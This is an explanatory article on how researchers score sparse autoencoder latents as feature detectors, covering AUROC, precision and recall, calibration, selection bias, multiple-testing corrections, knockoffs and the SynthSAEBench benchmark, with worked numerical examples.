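# Scoring whether interpretability latents detect features: AUROC, calibration and sparse autoencoders

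## Latents, features and detection scores

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given input. Each number is the output of one latent. Researchers hope that a latent is positive when the input has some recognizable property, such as French text or a mention of a dog, and zero otherwise. A detection score measures how well the latent does this. One common score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), depends only on how the latent ranks inputs. Precision, recall and calibration measure other aspects of detection, and a latent can do well on one of them and badly on another.

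### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A language model has one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each coordinate of the vector is a neuron, and many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper instead treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

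Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading one feature picks up interference from the features it overlaps with. This works because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single number. Each feature is present with probability p. The first adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A value of 0 means that either both are present or neither is. At p = 0.01, both are present in only one in 10,000 inputs, and a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers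 about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

The gap between linear and nonlinear readouts also matters at realistic sizes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million concepts, of which a hundred are active at once. They estimate that nonlinear methods that exploit sparsity need about 920 dimensions to recover them, while linear methods need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096 dimensions.

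### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *a* into latent values *z*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *a* from *z*:

z = σ(W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix W and adds a bias c, which yields one number per latent, its pre-activation. The function σ then sets small values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of D, and sums the results with a bias b. The columns of D form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activations *a* and their reconstruction â. Either a penalty on the latent values or a limit inside σ keeps most latents at zero.

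Three versions of σ are common in the literature. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent fires (takes a value above zero) depends on the pre-activations of the other latents. The average number of latents that fire per input is called L0.

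The dictionary is usually wider than the activation vector, since superposition implies more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They called the latents "features", as much of the early literature did. Later authors tend to distinguish latents from features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned encoder-decoder component and "feature" for the property that it may capture. The distinction is worth keeping because the autoencoder is trained without labels, and its loss favors good reconstruction from few latents, whether or not each latent matches a feature.

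A variational encoder outputs a probability distribution for each latent instead of the single value an ordinary encoder outputs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) examines a kind that produces a mean and a variance for each latent. During sampling, a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and variance replaces the fixed value before the TopK step.

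### Where the labels come from

Scoring a latent requires labels that record whether each input has the feature. The cleanest labels come from synthetic data. A researcher fixes a set of directions, randomly draws which features are present in each sample, gives each one a strength, and adds up the scaled directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a large scale. The autoencoder trains only on the sums, and the random draw supplies perfect labels. However, the synthetic data may not be realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that some real features may not be linear directions, that the benchmark's correlations and hierarchies are simplified, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap.

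Board games are a compromise, because a network trained on transcripts of chess moves is a real trained network and the rules of chess determine the state of the board exactly. Correct labels can still mislead, however. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment on such networks in which supervised probes (classifiers trained on labels to read a property from the raw activations) missed a high accuracy threshold on 6 of 15 strategy concepts. For those concepts, a latent may score poorly because the network never encoded the property well. The opposite error occurred at an early layer where probes found little information about the board. Dictionaries still reconstructed the board there with a score of 0.52, but the score dropped to 0.01 when the experimenters masked pieces on their starting squares, which showed that most of the apparent success had come from pieces that had not moved.

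People or language models have to label ordinary text. People disagree about labels. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to false statements, annotators marked phrases in several languages, and in some cases both annotators working in a language disagreed with the lead annotator's English reference. Language models are cheaper and can label far more text, but they need instructions that settle borderline cases. In *AxBench* (2025), a model is prompted to rate the presence of a concept from 0 to 2, where 1 covers a concept that is "minimally or awkwardly incorporated". Converting these ratings to yes-or-no labels requires deciding whether a 1 counts as present, and that decision changes which latents look good.

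Missing labels can also distort detection scores. The annotation model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) labels the text of a 1.5-trillion-token corpus from a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts. Its training data record only the concepts a passage contains, not those it lacks. If a researcher treats every unlabelled passage as a negative, a latent that correctly fires on a concept the annotator missed is scored as wrong.

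The label may also name the wrong thing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that a concept natural to people, such as "is the letter L", may correspond to two features inside the network, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A latent that tracks capital L perfectly would then miss every lowercase example. More careful annotation wouldn't fix this, because the annotator made no mistake.

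### Pairing a latent with a feature

A dictionary may hold thousands of unlabeled latents, so a researcher has to decide which latent goes with which feature before scoring.

One way to match latents to features is to compare their directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In one-to-one matching, an algorithm pairs latents with ground-truth features so that the total similarity is as high as possible and no two latents share a feature. A looser rule matches each latent to its nearest direction and lets several latents match the same one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the looser rule to latents from separately trained autoencoders and counts a match when the similarity reaches 0.7. The choice of rule affects the reported result. Shi and colleagues point out that published recovery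 rates for synthetic features use different matching criteria and different data, so they can't be read as measurements of the same quantity.

Matching by direction requires the true directions, which are available for synthetic data but unknown for a language model. It also ignores when a latent fires. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) observes that directional similarity is computed from the weights alone, so it does not test whether two latents are active on the same tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, even in autoencoders that reconstruct their input exactly, two latents can share a direction and never fire together, for example when they divide the inputs between them, or point in perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion.

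In practice, too, latents can have similar directions but agree little as detectors. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compares an autoencoder at its random starting point with the same autoencoder after training. With one-to-one matching of directions, the average similarity was already 0.895. With matching by firing patterns instead, similarity in the TopK autoencoder started at 0.13.

The other way to pair a latent with a feature is to score every latent against the labels and keep the best. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compute the AUROC of each latent's raw value, without training a classifier, and select the best latent on data resembling the training set. This tests whether a single latent isolates the feature, which is stricter than testing whether some combination of latents contains the information.

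But the best of thousands of latents may score well by chance. Suppose there are ten inputs, four of them with the feature, and a latent unrelated to the feature takes a different value on each input. There are 210 ways to choose which four inputs rank highest, so the latent ranks them perfectly with probability 1/210. In a dictionary of 4,096 such latents, about twenty would be expected to score perfectly. To guard against this, the latent can be chosen on one portion of the data and scored on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a latent that separated two classes of detector event with an AUROC of 0.832 on the data used to select it and 0.840 on held-out events, so the first score is unlikely to be due to chance. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses the same procedure to find latents for workers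 and excavators in a model that processes images of construction sites.

### The scores, on ten inputs

Once a latent and a feature are paired, the latent supplies a detection score for each input: the number by which one ranks inputs for that feature. In the simplest case it is the latent's own value. (Some papers use "detection score" for something else. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) it measures how well a language model, given a written description of a latent, can tell which texts make the latent fire. *SAEBench* (2025) has a similar test. There the latent's firing serves as the truth and the description is on trial.)

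In an example with ten inputs, four have the feature, and the latent's values on them are 3.0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0. The other six lack it, and the latent's value is 0.9 on one and 0 on the other five. The prevalence of the feature, the share of inputs that have it, is 40%.

Suppose one flags every input whose value reaches some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of inputs with the feature that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of inputs without it that do. Lowering the threshold raises one or both:

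| Flag values of at least | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It starts at (0, 0), where nothing is flagged, and ends at (1, 1). AUROC is the area under this curve. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5 on average.

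The same number has a more intuitive reading. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the feature scores above a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score with > score without) + ½ P(score with = score without)

The four inputs with the feature and the six without it form 24 pairs. The inputs at 3.0 and 2.1 each score above all six inputs without the feature. The input at 0.4 scores above the five zeros but below 0.9. The input at 0 scores below 0.9 and ties with the five zeros, and each tie counts as half a point. The AUROC is therefore (6 + 6 + 5 + 2.5)/24 = 0.8125. The area under the curve gives the same value. The curve has a height of 1/2 up to a false positive rate of 1/6, where it jumps to 3/4, and then it rises in a straight line to 1. The area is 1/12 + 35/48 = 0.8125. The sloped segment comes from the inputs tied at zero, which the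 latent's activations can't rank.

Precision and recall depend only on whether the latent fires on each input, not on how its activations rank the inputs. Precision is the share of firings that occur on inputs with the feature. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of inputs with the feature on which the latent fires. The latent fires on four inputs (with activations 3.0, 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4), and three of those have the feature, so precision is 3/4. Four inputs have the feature and the latent fires on three of them, so recall is also 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 3/4 here.

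All of these figures depend on the labels. Suppose the annotator overlooked the feature in the input at 0.9. With that label corrected, five inputs have the feature and five don't, and the latent ranks the input with the feature higher in 22.5 of the 25 pairs, counting each tie as half. The same latent's AUROC rises to 0.90, its precision to 1 and its recall to 4/5.

A detector is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, about 70% have the feature, and likewise for every other probability it assigns. With the original labels, a detector that assigned 3/4 when this latent fired and 1/6 when it did not would be calibrated on the ten inputs, since three of the four inputs on which the latent fires have the feature, as does one of the other six. The latent's own activation of 3.0 is a strength on an arbitrary scale, not a probability.

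A detector can be held to three standards. The first is ranking inputs well, which is enough for someone who wants to search a large body of text and read the strongest examples first. The second is firing correctly, which matters when a researcher takes the list of active latents as a description of what an input contains. The third is giving correct probabilities, which let a user weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

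## The case for scoring latents by AUROC

Ranking is the easiest of the three standards for a latent to meet, and AUROC is a convenient way to measure it. AUROC requires no unit or threshold, its expected value doesn't change with the prevalence of the feature, and it has an established significance test. The main risk, as noted, is that the best of thousands of latents may score well by chance.

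### Scale, thresholds and prevalence

The values of a latent have no natural unit. If you double a latent's encoder weights and bias in a ReLU autoencoder and halve its decoder direction, its values double but the reconstruction stays the same. Many researchers remove this freedom by giving every decoder direction a length of 1, as Yu and Olson (2026) do in *VFUSE*, a search for latents that detect dangerous proteins. Even then, the values depend on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and models.

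AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare latents from different models, or latents with other kinds of detector, as *AxBench* does. A common alternative is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. It doesn't depend on the unit either, but it is sensitive to outliers. The latent in the example of ten inputs has an AUROC of 0.8125 and a Cohen's d of 1.34. If its strongest activation were 30 instead of 3, AUROC would stay the same but d would fall to 0.89, even though the only change is that a correct detection got stronger. In practice the two measures often agree. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected latents by Cohen's d, repeated the analysis with AUROC, and got similar results.

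AUROC also doesn't require researchers to choose a threshold for each latent. The obvious threshold, zero, is much stricter for some latents than for others. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, one latent that passed the researchers' tests fired on 14% of events and another fired on 49%.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence because every comparison involves one input with the feature and one without it. Suppose the ten-input example contained a hundred copies of each input that lacks the feature. The AUROC would still be 0.8125, but precision would fall from 3/4 to 3/103. A researcher studying a rare feature can therefore score latents on a balanced sample and expect about the same AUROC at the feature's natural prevalence.

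This holds only if the inputs without the feature are typical of those the latent will receive in use. The neutrino study found a latent that responds to events with a strong, clean signal. Its AUROC was 0.911 for separating bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones, but 0.821 for separating them from dim, clean ones.

### The Mann–Whitney test

The Mann–Whitney test is a standard way to check whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. Its statistic, U, is the same pair count that gives AUROC (19.5 of the 24 pairs in the ten-input example). A computer can find U without going through the pairs, by ranking all the inputs from lowest to highest:

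AUROC = (R − n₊(n₊ + 1)/2) / (n₊n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of inputs with and without the feature, and R is the sum of the ranks of the inputs that have it. Tied inputs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In the ten-input example, the six zeros each get rank 3.5. The inputs with the feature have ranks 10, 9, 7 and 3.5, so R is 29.5 and the AUROC is (29.5 − 10)/24 = 0.8125, as before.

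The test assumes that the latent is unrelated to the feature, so any four of the ten inputs are equally likely to be the ones with the feature. Of the 210 possible choices, 13 give an AUROC of 0.8125 or more. The one-sided p-value is 13/210, or about 0.06, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A high score can arise by chance in a sample this small.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, used AUROC and this test to name single neurons in image classifiers. Their method, INVERT, searches for the label, or logical combination of labels, with the highest AUROC for a given neuron. An earlier method, Network Dissection, measures how much the image region that activates a neuron overlaps with a mask drawn around an object. Bykov and colleagues compared the two methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. On three classifiers,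 INVERT named between 73% and 87% of these neurons correctly, and Network Dissection named about 19%. The comparison favors INVERT somewhat, because training pushes an output neuron to respond more strongly to its own class than to others, which is close to what AUROC measures. The masks in this comparison were also rough, because they were made from bounding boxes.

INVERT tends to give neurons narrow descriptions. For one neuron, the best description was "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUROC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a description that covered at least 1% of the images, the best AUROC fell to 0.82. Narrow categories are often easier to separate from everything else, so a search for the highest AUROC may favor rare features even though prevalence doesn't affect the expected AUROC of a given feature.

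Ties matter much more for latents than for ordinary neurons, because a latent is zero on most inputs. Bykov and colleagues' AUROC formula counts a tie as 0. This makes little difference for a neuron that rarely takes the same value twice, but it would lower the score in the ten-input example from 0.81 to 0.71, and a latent that never fired would score 0 instead of 0.5.

Software can also break ties in a way that creates false discoveries. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, studied how a model represents ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, using a dictionary of 65,536 latents whose outputs were more than 99% zeros. A common sorting function ordered the tied zeros by their row in the data. Since each class occupied its own block of rows, latents that were zero on both classes appeared to respond more strongly to one of them. An early version of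 the analysis found about 14,000 such latents for each group of pictures, and giving tied values their average rank removed them.

### From token values to one score per text

A latent has a separate value on every token, but a label usually applies to a whole text. So the researcher has to pool the token values into one score before computing AUROC, usually by taking their maximum or mean.

Suppose that a latent has a value of 5.0 on one token of a 100-token text, 0.3 on twenty tokens of another 100-token text, and zero on all the other tokens. The maximum ranks the first text higher, by 5.0 to 0.3, but the mean ranks the second higher, by 0.06 to 0.05. The maximum suits a feature that a single word can establish, such as the mention of a dog. The mean dilutes a brief mention in a long document, but it suits a property that runs through the whole text, such as its language.

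Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps the strongest response and is less sensitive to text length and repeated words. Length can still matter because a longer text gives the latent more chances to fire by mistake. If a latent has an independent 1% chance of firing wrongly on each token, the chance of at least one false firing is 47% in a 64-token text and 92% in a 256-token text. A useless latent would then get an AUROC well above 0.5 whenever the texts with the feature were longer. Ma and colleagues avoided this by cutting all their texts into 64-token pieces.

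Repeated words cause a similar problem. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how a language model represents its assistant persona, a latent had to fire on at least 40% of samples to count as characteristic of a token. The words "you" and "I" can occur several times in a sample. With two occurrences, a latent that fires on each independently with probability 0.4 fires at least once with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The study therefore raised the requirement for these words to 60%.

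INVERT takes the mean by default. Yu and Olson did the same for proteins, averaging each latent over the amino acids and over the steps the model takes to produce a structure, though they note that this discards information about where in the protein a latent fires. They also matched dangerous and harmless proteins by length and checked that length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC below 0.55. The neutrino study needed no pooling because its model condenses each event into a single vector.

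### The best of many useless latents

The next step is to choose a latent. How high the best of many useless latents will score by chance follows from the sampling error of AUROC. Consider a latent that is unrelated to the feature and never takes the same value twice. Each pair of inputs adds 0 or 1 to U with equal probability, which has a variance of 1/4. Pairs that share an input are correlated, because an input that outranks one random input is more likely to outrank another. The probability that it outranks both is 1/3 instead of 1/4, so the covariance is 1/12. Adding up these terms and dividing by the squared number of pairs gives the variance of the AUROC, and its square root is the standard deviation:

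SD = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋))

With 50 texts that have the feature and 50 that lack it, the standard deviation of a useless latent's AUROC is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058, so a single useless latent will usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. But sparse autoencoders often have 16,384 latents, as do several that Ma and colleagues studied. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,384 useless latents has an expected AUROC of about 0.5 + 3.97 × 0.058 = 0.73. It would fall between about 0.70 and 0.76 nine times out of ten.

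More data shrink the effect:

| Texts with the feature | Texts without it | Standard deviation | Expected best of 16,384 useless latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.041 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.55 |

With only 50 positive examples, the standard deviation of the AUROC estimate can't fall below about 0.041, however many negative examples there are. The number of positive examples therefore limits the precision of AUROC for a rare feature, even though prevalence doesn't affect its expected value.

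The calculation assumes that the latents are independent and have no ties. Real latents violate both assumptions, and each violation generally makes 0.73 too high. Latents that fire on the same texts behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but this lowers the expected maximum slowly. With only 1,000 independent latents, it would still be about 0.69. Ties have a larger effect. If a latent fires on only 5 of the 100 texts, its AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.022 and reaches only 0.55 even if all five texts have the feature. The figure of 0.73 is therefore most realistic for latents that fire on many of the texts, which is more common when the texts are long.

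Scoring the chosen latent on new data removes the selection bias. If a useless latent scored 0.73 because it happened to fit the first 100 texts, its expected score on another 100 is 0.5, no matter how many latents were considered. A latent that does detect the feature loses only the part of its score that was due to chance.

The new data have to be independent of the old. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SeqMaestro*, a system that searches DNA and RNA for predictive patterns. In one task, they classified segments from 1,362 larger regions of the mouse genome. They kept all the segments from a region in the same portion of the data, so that a pattern specific to one region wouldn't be mistaken for a general one.

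Leaving out one input at a time is a weaker safeguard, because the remaining inputs are almost the same each time. Agate used this procedure with roughly 25 pictures in most classes and kept latents with an AUROC of at least 0.85. By the reasoning above, the best of 65,536 useless latents would be expected to score about 0.83, just below that cutoff. The latents it kept scored much higher, with a median of at least 0.997 in every group, and they also had to distinguish the pictures from 10,000 random image patches. Agate leaves a test with shuffled labels to later work.

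### Held-out data and matched controls

The neutrino study is one of the most careful applications of the protocol. It uses simulated events in IceCube, a detector that records flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. The researchers split a million events into five separate sets: 75% to train the autoencoder, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate latents (the discovery set), 6% to test the candidates and 2% for experiments in which they altered the latents. They fixed the rules before each test. To become a primary candidate, any of the 1,024 latents had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set and pass a series of matched controls.

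Latent 195, which scored 0.832 and 0.840 as noted earlier, fires on events dominated by noise-prone pulses. Latent 640, which fires on bright, clean events, scored 0.913 on the discovery set and 0.911 on the test set. Such close agreement is expected with so many events. Even with only 1,000 events in each class, the best of 1,024 uninformative latents should score only about 0.54, so selection bias was a minor threat in this study.

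Confounding was a bigger problem. Noisy events also tend to be dim, so a latent that tracks brightness could look like a noise detector, even on held-out data. The researchers therefore recomputed the AUROC on events matched for the number of pulses, the total amount of light and other nuisance variables. On the test set, matching lowered the AUROC of latent 640 from 0.911 to 0.787, which suggests that part of its original score came from those variables. Latent 195 scored 0.854 after matching, but with fewer controls, because the number of ordinary pulses almost determines whether an event counts as clean or noisy, and some matching schemes therefore left no usable pairs.

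The researchers rejected most of the other candidates. Latent 946, for example, fired on only 1.4% of events, and its AUROC was 0.601, which fell to 0.510 after matching. Someone who looked only at its top examples might still have called it a clean-event detector, because clean events were 15 times as common among its strongest activations as in the data overall. None of the rejected latents listed in the study scored above 0.67 on the discovery set, so the 0.75 requirement would have excluded them even without the controls.

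To test whether a different autoencoder would contain the same latents, which held-out events can't show, the researchers trained three more autoencoders from different random starting points. All three had a counterpart to latent 640, with test scores from 0.874 to 0.996, and two of these counterparts passed every control. Latent 195 had weaker counterparts in two of the autoencoders and none in the third. Both scored about 0.75, and neither passed every control.

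Randomly chosen latents can serve as another control. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts a language model's errors on multiple-choice questions from selected latents. Its average AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.761 for a classifier built on random latents. Selecting the latents therefore added only 0.014.

### Correcting for many tests

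A researcher who wants a list of every latent related to a feature, not just the best one, needs to correct the p-values for the number of tests. Yu and Olson did this in their search for latents that detect virulence, a protein's capacity to cause harm. They ran 275 virulent proteins and 275 harmless ones through the protein design model RFdiffusion3 and trained autoencoders with 12,288 latents on its internal activations. They then computed each latent's AUROC and Mann–Whitney p-value. If all 12,288 latents were unrelated to virulence, about 614 would still pass the usual cutoff of 0.05 without a correction.

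The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below 0.000004. Yu and Olson used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/12,288, where k is its position in the list. Every latent up to that position counts as a discovery. Under standard assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, at most 5% of the discoveries are false on average.

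The procedure found about 70 latents at the sixth of the model's 18 blocks and about 340 at the twelfth, of which about 17 might be false positives. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.819 (the abstract gives 0.84). Chance can't plausibly explain this score, since the best of 12,288 useless latents should reach only about 0.60 with this much data. The score may still be slightly too high, because the main text describes no held-out test for individual latents.

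The other latents can be statistically significant without detecting virulence well. With 340 discoveries, the cutoff is a p-value of about 0.0014, which a latent can reach with an AUROC of about 0.58 when there are 275 proteins in each group. The p-values are also calculated as if the proteins were independent, although many share an ancestor and a similar structure. Yu and Olson measured the effect of this on classifiers that combined many latents. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.877 when they split the proteins at random and 0.817 when they kept related proteins together. They don't report the same comparison for single latents, whose p-values are probably too small for the same reason.

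The right correction depends on how the list of latents will be used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested 24,576 latents for differences between the successes and failures of the language model GPT-2 small. It used t-tests, which compare averages, and the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery. The stated reason for using Holm is that a person would read a description of every latent on the list. A false entry would waste that person's time or, worse, be given a convincing explanation. Benjamini–Hochberg makes more sense for a first screening, when missing a good latent is worse than checking a bad one.

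### Knockoffs

All these methods test one latent at a time, so they can list many latents that carry the same information. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests latents jointly. It gives each latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels. A classifier then receives both the latents and the knockoffs. A latent that adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide is equally likely to get a larger or smaller weight than its knockoff.

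This symmetry makes it possible to estimate the number of false discoveries. Let W be the size of a latent's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a threshold t, the number of latents with W below −t indicates how many useless latents probably have W above t. The method chooses the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

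Enkhbayar applied the method to 512 latents from an autoencoder trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The test data were 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, labeled as positive or negative. Of the latents, 129 passed, and the formula implies that at most 11 fell below the corresponding negative threshold.

The guarantee requires knockoffs that match the true distribution of the latents. It is weaker in practice because Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for values that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents, leaving out those that rarely activate.

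Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents tested carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent can fail the knockoff test when the sample is too small or when another latent already supplies the same information. For example, two latents could each have a high AUROC for separating positive reviews from negative ones, yet the classifier might need only one of them. Knockoffs are useful for finding a set of latents that each add information, but a latent that fails the test may still be a good detector.

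## The case for scoring the decision to fire

A latent can rank inputs well and still fire on many that lack the feature. These errors matter because the decoder rebuilds the activations only from the latents that fire, and because people read the list of active latents as a description of the input. Precision, recall and F1 at the latent's own threshold are the natural scores for both uses.

### False firings on rare features

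The case for scoring the decision to fire is strongest for rare features. Suppose a feature occurs on 0.1% of tokens, and a latent fires on 99% of the tokens that have it and 1% of those that don't. In a million tokens, 1,000 have the feature, and the latent fires on 990 of them. It also fires on 9,990 of the other 999,000. Precision is 990/10,980, or about 9%, and F1 is 0.17. The AUROC is between 0.985 and 0.995, depending on how the activations for correct firings rank against those for false ones.

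In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For 90% precision at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.011%, or one false firing per 9,000 tokens without the feature. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason in applications that must limit the share of detections that are false.

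AUROC barely responds to such a change. If the strength of a firing carries no information about whether it is correct, then AUROC = (1 + r − f)/2. Reducing f from 1% to zero adds only 0.005, so for rare features AUROC mostly reflects recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, three latents of this kind would score as follows:

| Recall | False positive rate | AUROC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
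| 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 9% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.80 | 86% | 0.71 |

The latent with the highest AUROC is the only one whose firings are usually wrong. False firings also add up across a dictionary. If each of 4,096 latents had a false positive rate of 1%, about 41 of them would fire wrongly on a typical input.

### SynthSAEBench

Measuring precision this finely requires almost perfect labels, which synthetic data can supply. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, has 16,384 known features in a space of 768 dimensions. The features have random directions, adjusted by a short optimization to reduce overlap. Even so, the average feature has a neighbor with a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

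To generate a sample, the program first draws a normal random number for each feature and marks the feature as present if the number exceeds a cutoff. The cutoffs make a few features common and most rare, with base probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%. The random numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.

The program then imposes a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Two children of the same parent can't be present together. Each feature still present gets a random strength, typically between 4 and 5, and a child's strength also scales with its parent's. On average 34 features are present, so the average prevalence is about 0.2%.

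The standard test uses autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a language model probably has more features than any dictionary has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds on 200 million samples each, with L0 between 15 and 45. Besides ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, they tested three others:

- BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of firings can differ between samples.
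- Matryoshka autoencoders add a requirement to BatchTopK. The first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages the early latents to represent general features.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next.

The benchmark uses the looser matching rule, which pairs each latent with the feature nearest in direction (ignoring sign), even if another latent is matched to it too. It then scores each latent's firings against its matched feature and averages precision, recall and F1 over all latents. At least 12,288 features are not matched to any latent and don't affect the averages, so a high F1 would show that the latents fire correctly but not that they capture every feature in a sample.

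### Probes and latents on the same data

The Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes on the activations to detect the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. So even with a nearly perfect ranking, about 2% of the probes' detections were wrong, and they missed about 3% of occurrences.

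The difference between 0.974 and 0.88 overstates the probes' advantage. Each probe had its own threshold, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose from 499 candidates to maximize F1 on labeled validation data, while the latents' thresholds were fixed at zero. The features also differed, since the probes covered the most common ones and each latent was scored on whichever feature it matched. The benchmark's measures for latents don't include AUROC, so it isn't clear how much of the gap better thresholds would close.

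An F1 of 0.88 is not a ceiling either. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report that, in a version of the test with 16,384 latents, their method BeFOND had a higher F1 than the autoencoders they compared it with.

The ranking of architectures is less settled than the original results suggest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports separate runs on SynthSAEBench in which TopK autoencoders recovered the feature directions best and Matryoshka ones worst, with average similarities of 0.825 and 0.375 at an L0 of 100 firings per sample. However, these runs measured directions instead of firings, and the original tests didn't include plain TopK or an L0 this high.

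Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct firings. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction in the original tests but a poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, its reconstruction improved further and its F1 fell. They suggest that it chooses latents flexibly enough to fit the overlap with latents whose features are absent. The decoder's use of a firing is therefore a reason to check it, since that use isn't evidence that the firing is correct.

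### How L0 trades precision for recall

As L0 rose from 15 to 45, recall increased and precision fell. A higher L0 lets weaker pre-activations through. Some come from features that are weakly present, which raises recall, and others come from interference between overlapping directions, which lowers precision.

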